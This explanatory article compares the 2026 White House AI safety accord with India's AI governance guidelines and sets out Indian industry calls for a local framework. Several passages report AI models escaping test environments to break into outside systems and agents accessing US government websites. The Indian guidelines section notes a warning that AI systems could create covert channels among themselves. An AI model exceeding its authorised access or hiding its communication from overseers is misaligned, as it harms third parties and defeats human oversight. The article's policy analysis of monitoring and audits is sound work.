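# The call for an India-specific AI safety framework instead of a copy of the US accord

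## The October 2026 call for an Indian AI safety framework

On 4 October 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), the country's biggest news agency, reported that people in the Indian technology industry were calling for an Indian AI safety framework. Such a framework is a set of promises, tests and rules that an industry or country adopts to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or unintended behaviour. The people who spoke to PTI thought India should not copy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact that US President Donald Trump and executives of six technology firms had signed five days before the report.

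The signatories include the main American developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies make these, because training one takes enormous amounts of computing power, money and specialised staff. Far more companies build products on models trained by others. A bank, for example, may offer a Hindi-speaking assistant that sends each customer's question to a model in an American data centre and reads out the answer. PTI's speakers described India's AI industry as application-led, meaning that it consists mostly of such companies, and much of the case for a separate Indian framework depends on that description being accurate.

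The accord is a voluntary commitment, so no law obliges a company to make or keep the promises in it. A company that promises outside audits of its models and then drops them may damage its reputation with customers or governments, but it has not broken any law requiring the audits. A binding rule can have the same wording, but it creates a legal duty, and a regulator or court can punish a company for breaching it.

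The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads the government's AI policy work. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in March 2024, funds computing power, Indian-trained models, skills and safety projects. Its budget is Rs 10,372 crore, according to the government's Digital India programme. A crore is ten million, so this was about 1.25 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time.

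In November 2025 Nasscom, the trade association of the Indian IT industry, welcomed the government's AI Governance Guidelines for putting coordination ahead of control, as PTI reported in The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). *India's AI Breakthrough* (2025), published the same day, reports that Nasscom also liked the order of work in the guidelines: use existing statutes, find the real gaps, amend where needed, and only then consider a "horizontal" law, meaning a single law for AI in every sector. In October 2026 Nasscom's chairman asked for more than this.

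### What the speakers proposed

The chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, also runs Fractal Group, which sells AI and data analytics to large businesses. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026), the fullest version of the PTI report, gives his remarks the most space. He said that as models become more "agentic", meaning able to carry out a chain of steps without a person approving each one, businesses give them more access to company systems and more freedom to decide. He argued that safety work has to stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophe.

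Velamakanni then described the American accord as largely a push for self-policing by frontier companies, the European Union's approach as binding and risk-based, and China's as state-directed control. In his view, India should write a domestic commitment and use it as a building block for a global understanding. He said India could draw on its role in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and on the momentum from the AI Impact Summit it hosted in February 2026. He added that preventing the worst outcomes must not cut off people in India and the rest of the Global South from frontier models. An American signatory has little reason to raise that concern, but India gets its strongest models from abroad.

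Soumen Mandal, principal analyst at the technology market-research firm Counterpoint Research, was milder about the accord. India need not copy it but could take inspiration from it and move faster. He wanted an Indian commitment to cover four things:

- testing of AI systems before deployment
- independent audits, in which an outside party checks a company's safety measures
- reporting of serious problems
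- named people who answer for AI-related risks

Amit Khanna leads the automation practice at Grant Thornton Bharat, an accounting and consulting firm. He pointed out that India concentrates on building applications rather than major foundation models, the large general models on which others build. He therefore made two requests. AI should work reliably in vernacular languages, such as Tamil or Marathi, and in India's varied cultural settings. Companies should also not exploit what he called "AI knowledge asymmetry in the population", the gap between what a seller knows about an AI product and what its users know. Khanna gave no example, but a first-time borrower might mistake a lending app's chatbot for an adviser acting in their interest.

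Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder and chief executive of the voice AI company Gnani.ai, wanted foreign frontier models to follow the same rules as Indian ones. The speakers also disagreed about whether self-regulation could be enough, and Velamakanni firmly held that it could not.

These proposals are less specific to India than the headline implies. Mandal's four items would suit Brazil or Canada equally well, and the American accord already includes independent audits. Khanna's two requests start from the number of languages Indians use and the number of Indians who will encounter AI with little idea of how it works. Velamakanni's condition about access starts from India's position in the world market. A case for a different framework, rather than a locally signed copy of the American one, has to rest mostly on Khanna's and Velamakanni's points.

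The list of dangers behind the call is broader. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), an edited version of the same PTI report, divides the main concerns into catastrophic and individual harms. The catastrophic harms are large-scale cyberattacks, electoral interference and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power or payment networks. The individual harms are deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that pass for real), fraud and breaches of privacy.

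A framework needs different measures for the two groups. Even one successful attack on a power grid would be unacceptable, so the time to act is before a dangerous model reaches attackers, usually while it is still with a developer abroad. Voice-cloning fraud reaches large numbers of people one at a time, and banks, phone companies, social platforms and the police can act against it in India, whoever trained the model. The American accord contains promises by frontier developers, which apply mainly to the first group.

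Rediff also listed who should take part in an Indian commitment: government, industry, academia, civil society and users, and not AI companies alone.

The call is a set of comments gathered by a news agency, not a joint statement or a study. The "industry experts" include people with commercial interests in regulation. Gopalan competes for customers with the foreign firms he wants regulated, and Nasscom's members would have to follow any rules. These interests are no reason to dismiss the speakers, and Velamakanni was arguing for more regulation of his own industry, which a trade-body chairman seldom does. But a handful of interviews cannot establish what Indian industry as a whole thinks. *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit* (Murali Krishnan, 2026) reported that other experts at the February summit had warned against letting big technology companies shape the rules.

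The central idea was not new either. Debroy (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, had already reported that experts at the February summit favoured light-touch governance and urged India not to copy the EU or the US. Two days later, a senior executive at Wipro, a large Indian IT services company, made much the same case against importing a European or American model, according to Business Today's *India Can Scale AI Like UPI Success* (2026). In July, Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quoted S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, as describing "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would draw lessons from both places without stifling innovation. In October, Velamakanni made the argument more forcefully and applied it to the US accord.

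### How far India's AI industry is application-led

In Indian policy, the term "application-led" is both a description and a recommendation, and the two are easy to confuse. In the Economic Survey 2025-26's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the finance ministry's economists recommend application-led development over frontier development. A few large firms hold the ability to train the biggest models, and their demand strains the supply of everything needed for training. Export restrictions on the most advanced processors widen India's gap with these firms. The economists say closing it would have prohibitive fiscal costs, and they think the frontier approach is becoming unsustainable anyway. They would spend the money on AI systems for particular fields that matter to the Indian economy.

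They wrote that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all," in a passage quoted by Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. They argued that countries that only use AI leave a few others to set its direction, standards, cultural leanings and prices.

The best figures on whether Indian firms mostly build applications come from the government's IndiaAI Mission. In 2025 the Mission had approved 30 AI applications and picked four start-ups to build foundation models, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. Those figures fit the description of Indian firms as application builders. But the Mission had by then received more than 500 proposals for foundation models, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation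 models*, so many people in India wanted to train models and the Mission funded very few of them.

By early 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was backing more teams, and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* puts the number shortlisted at 12. Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket launched models at the February summit. Gnani is Gopalan's company, so at least one person in PTI's report on an application-led industry trains his own models.

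These models are designed for Indian languages and are not frontier models. Construction World claims at most that they beat leading frontier models in some cases on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. That would be a real achievement, and useful to Indian offices that handle many scanned forms, but it is weak evidence of general ability.

The supply of chips also supports this. AI developers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Mission arranges for private providers to rent theirs to Indian start-ups and academics at a subsidised price. Storyboard18 reported that the pool held 34,381 GPUs from 14 providers in July 2025. By March 2026 it held 38,231, at around Rs 65 (less than a US dollar) per GPU per hour, according to figures a minister gave parliament (IANS, 2026). The pool had grown by about 11 per cent in eight months.

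According to the same parliamentary reply, the Mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 belonging to government entities, 46 to start-ups and small businesses, 30 to early-stage start-ups and 27 to academics and researchers. That works out to an average of about 200 chips per project, though they are not split evenly. The chips are also spread across data centres in six cities from Jamnagar to Hyderabad, whereas training one very large model requires many thousands of them wired closely together.

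At the upper end, Sarvam set out to build a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It was to have 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, for six months at a cost of Rs 246.71 crore, of which the government would cover Rs 98.68 crore. The project figures are third-hand, from veda.ng, an individual's website, which takes them from the news site MediaNama, which cited the *Economic Times*. If these figures are right, the project needed more than a tenth of the national pool, which could support about nine such runs at once if it did nothing else.

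The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, warned in 2025 that the eligibility conditions would leave some of the Mission's computing power idle. According to veda.ng, the later allocation figures support this warning.

Figures on AI use are a poor guide to what a country's AI industry makes, since a country could have hundreds of millions of chatbot users and hardly any AI companies. The available figures also reveal little about use in India. The Economic Survey 2025-26 cites World Bank data for April 2025 in which high-income countries accounted for 58.4 per cent of all AI use, upper-middle-income countries for 22.5 per cent and lower-middle-income countries for 18.7 per cent. India belongs to the lower-middle group, so its share was below 18.7 per cent, but the data do not narrow it further. The economists also cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 organisations, 88 per cent of which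 used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, but that sample is global.

The evidence supports the speakers' premise, with some qualifications. India has no frontier developer and no public computing pool that could support one soon. It does have a small group of model-builders, which grew between 2025 and 2026 with public money and works mainly on Indian languages. These figures describe what the government supports, so counting private firms by what they build might change the picture somewhat. India also has no settled way to measure how much of its AI is its own. In December 2026, experts in New Delhi were still discussing how to define and measure "AI sovereignty", according to IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026).

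India could influence the developers of frontier AI models even if it has few such models of its own. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singh et al. summarise an essay that argues against a "sovereignty moonshot" in computing. The essay recommends that India find the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, build capacity there (for instance, in packaging and testing processors) and use that capacity to bargain.

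### Adoption or the frontier

Some analysts come close to treating frontier risk as other countries' problem. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published three days before the PTI report, analysts contrasted India with places where fears of an existential threat had fuelled calls for a slowdown. They said India is not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate concern is spreading AI more widely and managing the consequences. Similarly, the finance ministry's economists propose letting people experiment first, then scaling up what works, and introducing binding duties only where the risks and the imbalances of power or knowledge are greatest.

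The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion that week, arguing that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The newspaper's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) had covered a more practical worry on 23 September, reporting that a series of recent incidents with AI agents had reopened the question of whether India needs binding oversight and independent testing of frontier systems.

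The analysts who put adoption first are right about where most Indians will run into trouble first. A misread Marathi sentence or a faked voice on the phone can do harm without superintelligence. But adoption also brings frontier models into India, which exposes its application-led industry to a risk that the Economic Survey 2025-26 describes under a different heading. The most widely deployed models are proprietary, and their users cannot see what the owner changes or how a change affects the model's behaviour. An Indian company can thoroughly test its lending assistant in six languages in March and be running on a different model in April without having changed its own code.

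## The White House accord that India was urged not to copy

If the model behind that lending assistant comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, its developer promised in September 2026 to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and to let outsiders check the monitoring. Trump posted the commitment on Truth Social on 29 September, as one page of text and one of signatures. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. On the same day, Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to use the new term instead of the old one, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

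Six executives signed the accord alongside Trump: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage at the company's developer conference for part of that day. Unlike the other five companies, Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which others train their models. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI to businesses through their cloud services, did not sign, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

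### The four layers

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a report by the Indian news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of the wording. Each company agrees to set up four layers of "controls and audits", beginning with monitoring. Its internal controls must track its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model does what its developer intends) during training and use. The risks to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promise to keep their models from hacking into computer systems or accessing them in unintended ways.

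One danger is that a criminal could use a model to find flaws in a bank's software, even if the model does exactly what its user asks. The other is that a model could do something nobody asked for, such as breaking into a stranger's server while trying to finish a test.

The accord mentions such break-ins because they had already happened. Mascellino wrote that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the capital markets regulator.

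The monitoring layer sets no threshold for how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, and the signatories did not promise to hold back dangerous models. Two companies could get the same worrying score on the same test and make opposite decisions about release, and both would be complying with the accord.

Under the second layer, each company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. The team's effectiveness depends largely on what it can do when an executive disagrees with it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord might not have changed the outcome, since it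 gives the internal team no stated right to delay a release.

The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. This is narrower than assessing whether the model is safe, so a company that planned very little monitoring could pass if it carried out that monitoring reliably.

An independent committee of the company's board of directors is at the top. It oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

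The reports go no further than this committee. According to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the companies do not promise to show audits to either group. Görgen, a critic of the accord, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's detection system missed a model's break-in at a hospital. The auditor tells the board committee, which makes sure engineers repair the system. The company has then met its commitments under the accord without telling the hospital, the government or the businesses that build products on the model. If the committee does nothing, the accord doesn't provide for any further step.

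### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and that the accord was "morally binding". That phrase has no legal effect, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. But a company that broke its promise would embarrass the president, who signed the document.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This could be the most important part of the accord, because it is the only way the accord provides for adding the missing tests and thresholds. However, the companies' own employees will write the standards that the companies have to meet.

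The signatories also accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," though this wording does not commit anyone to a bill or a date. Basu calls it a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* went further, telling its Indian readers that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

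On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it. He also said he would soon name an official to lead White House AI policy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In mid-October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force has followed up the accord, but it is unclear whether it grew out of the board Trump was considering.

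### The June order on access before release

The accord added to an earlier voluntary scheme. In June 2026 an executive order called for a framework that would give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes two of the administration's 2026 executive actions as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first, and the June order fits that description.

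Under the order, government officials can examine a finished model shortly before its public release, while under the accord, a company and its chosen auditor check the company's own procedures throughout training and use, and report to its board. A danger that emerged six months after release would fall under the accord and outside the order's 30-day window, but a government would still have no right to the auditor's report.

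Observers disagree about how voluntary the June arrangement is. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

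### The case for the accord and against it

The companies' argument is mostly about trust. In the text, they accept that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and they say they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned."

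The accord appeals to the White House because it was reached without regulation. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, called it "a form of protection" and admired the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

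Six rival companies, some of whose leaders disagree bitterly about the dangers of AI, accepted outside audits and board oversight on a single day. A bill with the same content would have had to get through Congress. But Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu describes him as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development.

Critics mostly object to how much the companies decide for themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argued that the accord leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The wording supports this, since each company designs its own controls and the auditor then checks the company against them. Görgen added that self-regulation had gone from a bet by the companies to state policy.

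The White House was the only outside party to sign, so its independence from the industry also matters. The Straits Times, citing federal records, reported that Brockman and his wife gave a combined 25 million US dollars in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not show that the accord is weak, but it makes Trump's signature a poor substitute for independent inspection.

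The same report cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll ended nine days before the signing, so it cannot show whether the accord eased public worry, as it was supposed to.

In November two people from the auditing trade pointed out that the accord requires an independent auditor but does not set out what qualifies someone to be one. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI systems. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who audits the AI auditors, under a headline that called the gap a "giant loophole". An auditor similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting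 careful ones.

Both writers would gain from rules that favour established audit firms, but they are right that a company has good reason to choose a cheap and undemanding auditor when it can choose any auditor and there is no common standard for the work.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force and the six companies agreed on some dates when they met on 3 December 2026, and that the White House published them that evening. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had replaced xAI on the list of companies. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

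| Layer | What each company agreed to | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

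This is progress, because anyone can now check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but the commitments are modest. A company has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no stated penalty.

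Besides discussing deadlines, the participants repeated the US government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. The accord's follow-up meetings are thus becoming a place where the US government and the six companies discuss new dangers without any other government present.

### What a copy would do in India

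If India copied the accord word for word, it would have no Indian signatories, because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and India has no such companies. The closest candidates, such as Sarvam AI and Gnani, could sign a version that was not limited to frontier models.

The US accord would fit Indian AI developers badly. Testing whether a model built to read Marathi forms can help someone make a chemical weapon would mostly waste money if far more capable models are already on the market. An independent board committee would be an odd requirement for a start-up whose directors are its founders and investors. The accord would also contain no commitments for the banks, insurers and phone companies whose chatbots could reach far more Indians.

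An Indian version could cover those companies instead. Engineers at the lender with the six-language assistant, for example, cannot monitor the model's training, which took place in another company's data centre. But they can record what the assistant tells borrowers, limit the systems it can open and raise an alarm when it tries to reach others. The American promise about unintended access is worth copying almost unchanged, because an agent with a login to customer accounts can do damage no matter who trained it. Tests for biological and chemical dangers should stay with the developer, which has the specialists and can change the model.

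The internal team and the board committee would suit a large lender well, since it already has internal auditors who report to its directors. The outside audit is harder to transfer, because the auditor's report goes out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model.

For such audits to be useful, the supplier would need to warn the lender before the model changes, report failures that affect the lender, and share its own audit findings. The accord doesn't promise any of this information. Only the developers can provide it, and most of the strongest developers are American. That lends some support to Ganesh Gopalan's demand that foreign frontier models follow the same rules as Indian ones, regardless of any commercial interest he has in it.

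A copy would also miss most of the dangers that prompted the Indian call. Of those in Rediff's version of the PTI report, the accord directly covers only large-scale cyberattacks. It implicitly covers attacks on power or payment networks, since many would begin with hacking. It does not mention electoral interference, deepfakes, fraud or breaches of privacy, nor does it address Amit Khanna's concerns about Indian languages and users who know little about AI. The accord's list of risks is open-ended, so a signatory could add deepfakes but would not have to. The accord does name biological and chemical threats, which the PTI report did not list among its main concerns but which endanger India as much as any other country.

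Indian users should get some of the accord's benefit even without an Indian signatory. If a developer sells the same model in both countries, a safeguard trained into it for American users also works for Indian users, at least in English. If better monitoring keeps a model from breaking into other people's systems, Indian systems are safer too. In the text's opening line, the companies name "the American people and the world" as the intended beneficiaries. As of early December, this benefit was still mostly prospective because none of the deadlines had arrived.

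People in India also have no way to verify this benefit. An auditor could satisfy the third layer by testing only in English. Indian regulators and customers have no right to the results, and India has no seat at the companies' standards meetings. Görgen complains that governments of the Global South are watching from the sidelines, which is accurate for the accord. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign it, including the Chinese companies whose models an Indian start-up can download and run itself.

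The accord's text also omits the pressure on companies to sign it. The Trump administration had forced one of the six companies to withdraw two models in June, and all six had reason to wonder what Washington might do if they refused. An Indian ministry seeking the same promises from them would need its own leverage, most obviously the number of customers they hope to win in India.

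## India's AI governance guidelines and its safety institute

India already had its own framework when PTI's speakers called for one. MeitY published it in November 2025, eleven months before the PTI report, and the government presented it again around the February 2026 summit. It consists of recommendations, so no company has signed it or has to follow it.

Work on the guidelines began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its principal scientific adviser. A subcommittee's draft went out for public comment in January 2025 and drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. That July, MeitY appointed an eleven-member committee to review the comments and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the public engineering university IIT Madras, chaired the committee.

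Unlike the White House accord, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) calls for India to govern the uses of AI through each sector's regulator, rather than regulate the underlying technology. For example, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, would oversee AI in lending. A compliance officer at an Indian bank would therefore have plenty of work under the guidelines but none under the accord.

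### Seven principles and six kinds of risk

The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from an RBI committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance:

- **Trust is the Foundation:** without trust, people will not adopt AI widely.
- **People First:** humans keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- **Innovation over Restraint:** other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
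- **Fairness and Equity:** developers test for discrimination, including against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability:** responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it has to take.
- **Understandable by Design:** users and regulators get explanations of how a system works, where that is technically feasible.
- **Safety, Resilience and Sustainability:** systems detect anomalies, give early warning and use resources sparingly.

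Most of these principles would fit any country's AI policy. The third, Innovation over Restraint, comes closest to a decision because under it, a regulator would favor innovation when the arguments are evenly balanced. The committee gave no method for judging when they are. A company can cite this principle to oppose an intervention that a regulator justifies under People First.

The committee also sorted the dangers of AI into six categories.

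| Category | Examples from the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, manipulated inputs to critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | A decision about someone's job based on inaccurate data |
| Transparency failures | Building a system with personal data without the person's consent |
| Systemic risks | Disruption from market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change |
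| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons |

This list covers nearly everything that worried PTI's speakers, and its entry on systemic risks has no counterpart in the accord. A country that gets its strongest models from abroad can lose them through a foreign government's decision. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, any Indian business that relied on them lost access.

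The committee was more worried about loss of control than its talk of innovation might suggest. It warned that advanced systems could create covert ways of communicating with one another. It proposes human approval at critical decision points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow to intervene, as in high-speed share trading. A company using AI can adopt all of these, but checking before release whether a model tends to evade control is mostly its developer's job. The accord, despite its gaps, sets higher expectations for that work than the committee does.

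The best example of a danger that an imported framework would miss is the use of AI to determine the sex of a foetus from prenatal scans. Indian law restricts prenatal diagnosis to prevent sex selection. The committee pointed out that people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images in this way, and asked for a review of the law with such models in mind. An American auditor checking a model for cyber and chemical dangers would have no reason to look for this misuse.

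The six categories are not ranked and set no threshold at which a company must act, so they do not amount to a risk assessment. The committee wanted the government to develop an India-specific assessment based on evidence of actual harm, with special attention to children and women. It also proposed a way to collect that evidence.

### The incident database

The proposal is for a national database of AI incidents. The committee used the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines an incident as an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as harm to people's health or rights, to property or to critical infrastructure.

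Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and the national system would query them. Companies could report their own failures confidentially and without the threat of a penalty, and individuals could also submit reports. Analysts would look for patterns, and policymakers would use the findings to decide which risks deserve attention.

Suppose six small lenders each notice that their voice assistant sometimes mishears the amount a customer wants to borrow, and each treats it as a minor fault. Someone who read all six lenders' reports together might find that they use the same speech model and that the errors cluster in one dialect, which no single lender could have discovered alone.

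Dropping penalties makes sense for encouraging companies to report failures, since a company that expects a fine will be tempted to call a fault a misunderstanding. But companies also fear lawsuits and lost customers, and confidentiality only partly relieves that fear. A voluntary database is therefore likely to miss the failures that companies most want to hide.

Since 2022, India has required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, and to keep their system logs for 180 days. In September 2026, ministry sources said that AI safety incidents already had to be reported to the authorities, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The sources may have meant the CERT-In rule, which would cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's server but probably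 not an assistant that gives a borrower the wrong interest rate in Marathi.

The database was slow to arrive. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government press office's summary for the February summit, still listed the reporting mechanism among the committee's recommendations but listed CERT-In under existing measures.

### Voluntary measures

The committee relied mainly on voluntary measures for companies. Its examples include Nasscom's playbook for developers, technical standards, collective pledges such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and internal or external audits. It wanted riskier products to do more, so a low-risk application might need only a transparency report and a way for users to complain, while an AI system in health or finance would need additional safeguards.

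The committee suggested that the government could reward companies that take part with public certification, technical help, venture capital and access to regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a product under supervision with some protection from legal liability. It hoped that competitors and civil society would notice when companies broke their promises, and that regulators and parliamentary committees would question those companies.

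Most of what Soumen Mandal asked for in his four requests to PTI was already Indian policy on paper. The guidelines provided for audits and incident reports, gave the safety institute the job of testing AI systems, and asked for clearly assigned responsibility. The guidelines alone do not show whether companies were doing any of this.

The committee expected some of these measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. It suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance over the next 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026.

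Banks were further along than most sectors. The RBI committee that supplied the seven sutras had also recommended that each bank's board approve an AI policy that covers outside suppliers and is reviewed annually. It wanted a tiered system for reporting AI failures, including biased decisions. The board's role is similar to the one in the White House accord, but designed for companies that buy AI and rarely train it.

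The technical standards are less specific to India than the rest of the guidelines. The guidelines list 26 AI standards from the Bureau of Indian Standards, and judging by their reference numbers, all 26 are adopted international standards. Indian exporters have good reason to prefer international standards, because foreign customers will recognise the certificates. The list also suggests that India needs its own rules for some parts of AI safety and can adopt existing ones unchanged for others.

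### The techno-legal approach

The Indian government uses the term "techno-legal" for governing AI through legal rules combined with technical measures built into the systems. An ordinary privacy law prohibits a company from sharing a customer's records without consent, and penalizes it afterwards if it does. A techno-legal system would block the records from being sent unless the customer had consented.

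The main example in the guidelines is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which makes the legal requirement to get consent a step in the software. India first used it in finance. A customer applying for a loan might allow her bank to share a year of statements with the lender. The system records her permission as a digital consent token, which authorizes the transfer.

"DEPA for AI Training" applies the idea to training data. A developer could train on personal data through privacy-preserving tools, and an auditor could more easily check how the developer had used it. The committee acknowledged that these tools can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks and do little to prevent harm after training. For example, a model trained on hospital records used with patients' consent could still give dangerous advice.

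MeitY has taken steps towards using this idea. On 31 October 2026, its secretary, S. Krishnan, unveiled a handbook on DEPA for AI Training (Hindustan Times, *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy*, 2026).

India has better reasons than most countries to build safeguards into its digital infrastructure. Its UPI payment system and Aadhaar identity system already reach enormous numbers of people, and a safeguard built into either applies to every company that connects to it. The method works best where India runs the system or can set the terms for joining it. A consent token can protect an Indian patient's scan from an Indian start-up, but it has no effect on a model that an American developer has already trained on other data.

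### The action plan

The committee divided the work into short, medium and long term.

| Term | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Short | Set up the governance bodies; develop the Indian risk assessment; find gaps in the law; adopt voluntary measures; settle who is liable for what; prepare the incident database |
| Medium | Publish common standards; amend laws where needed; run the incident database; try out sandboxes in high-risk fields |
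| Long | Review the framework; adopt new laws for new risks and capabilities; study possible future risks |

The order is sensible, since a risk assessment should come before the standards that depend on it. But the committee set no dates for the three terms, so nobody can show that the incident database, planned for the medium term, is late. By contrast, the American companies had agreed by December 2026 on dates for hiring their auditors.

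One short-term step was complete within six months, when MeitY set up the two new bodies that were to run the rest.

### The governance group and the expert committee

The committee had recommended a small, permanent AI Governance Group under the principal scientific adviser to coordinate policy across the government. The group's suggested members included the home and foreign ministries, along with regulators such as the RBI, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board.

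In April 2026 the government created a somewhat different body, the AI Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and his deputy, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chairman. MeitY's order lists eight more members, including the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog and a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat. The rest are senior civil servants from MeitY and the departments for telecommunications, economic affairs and science.

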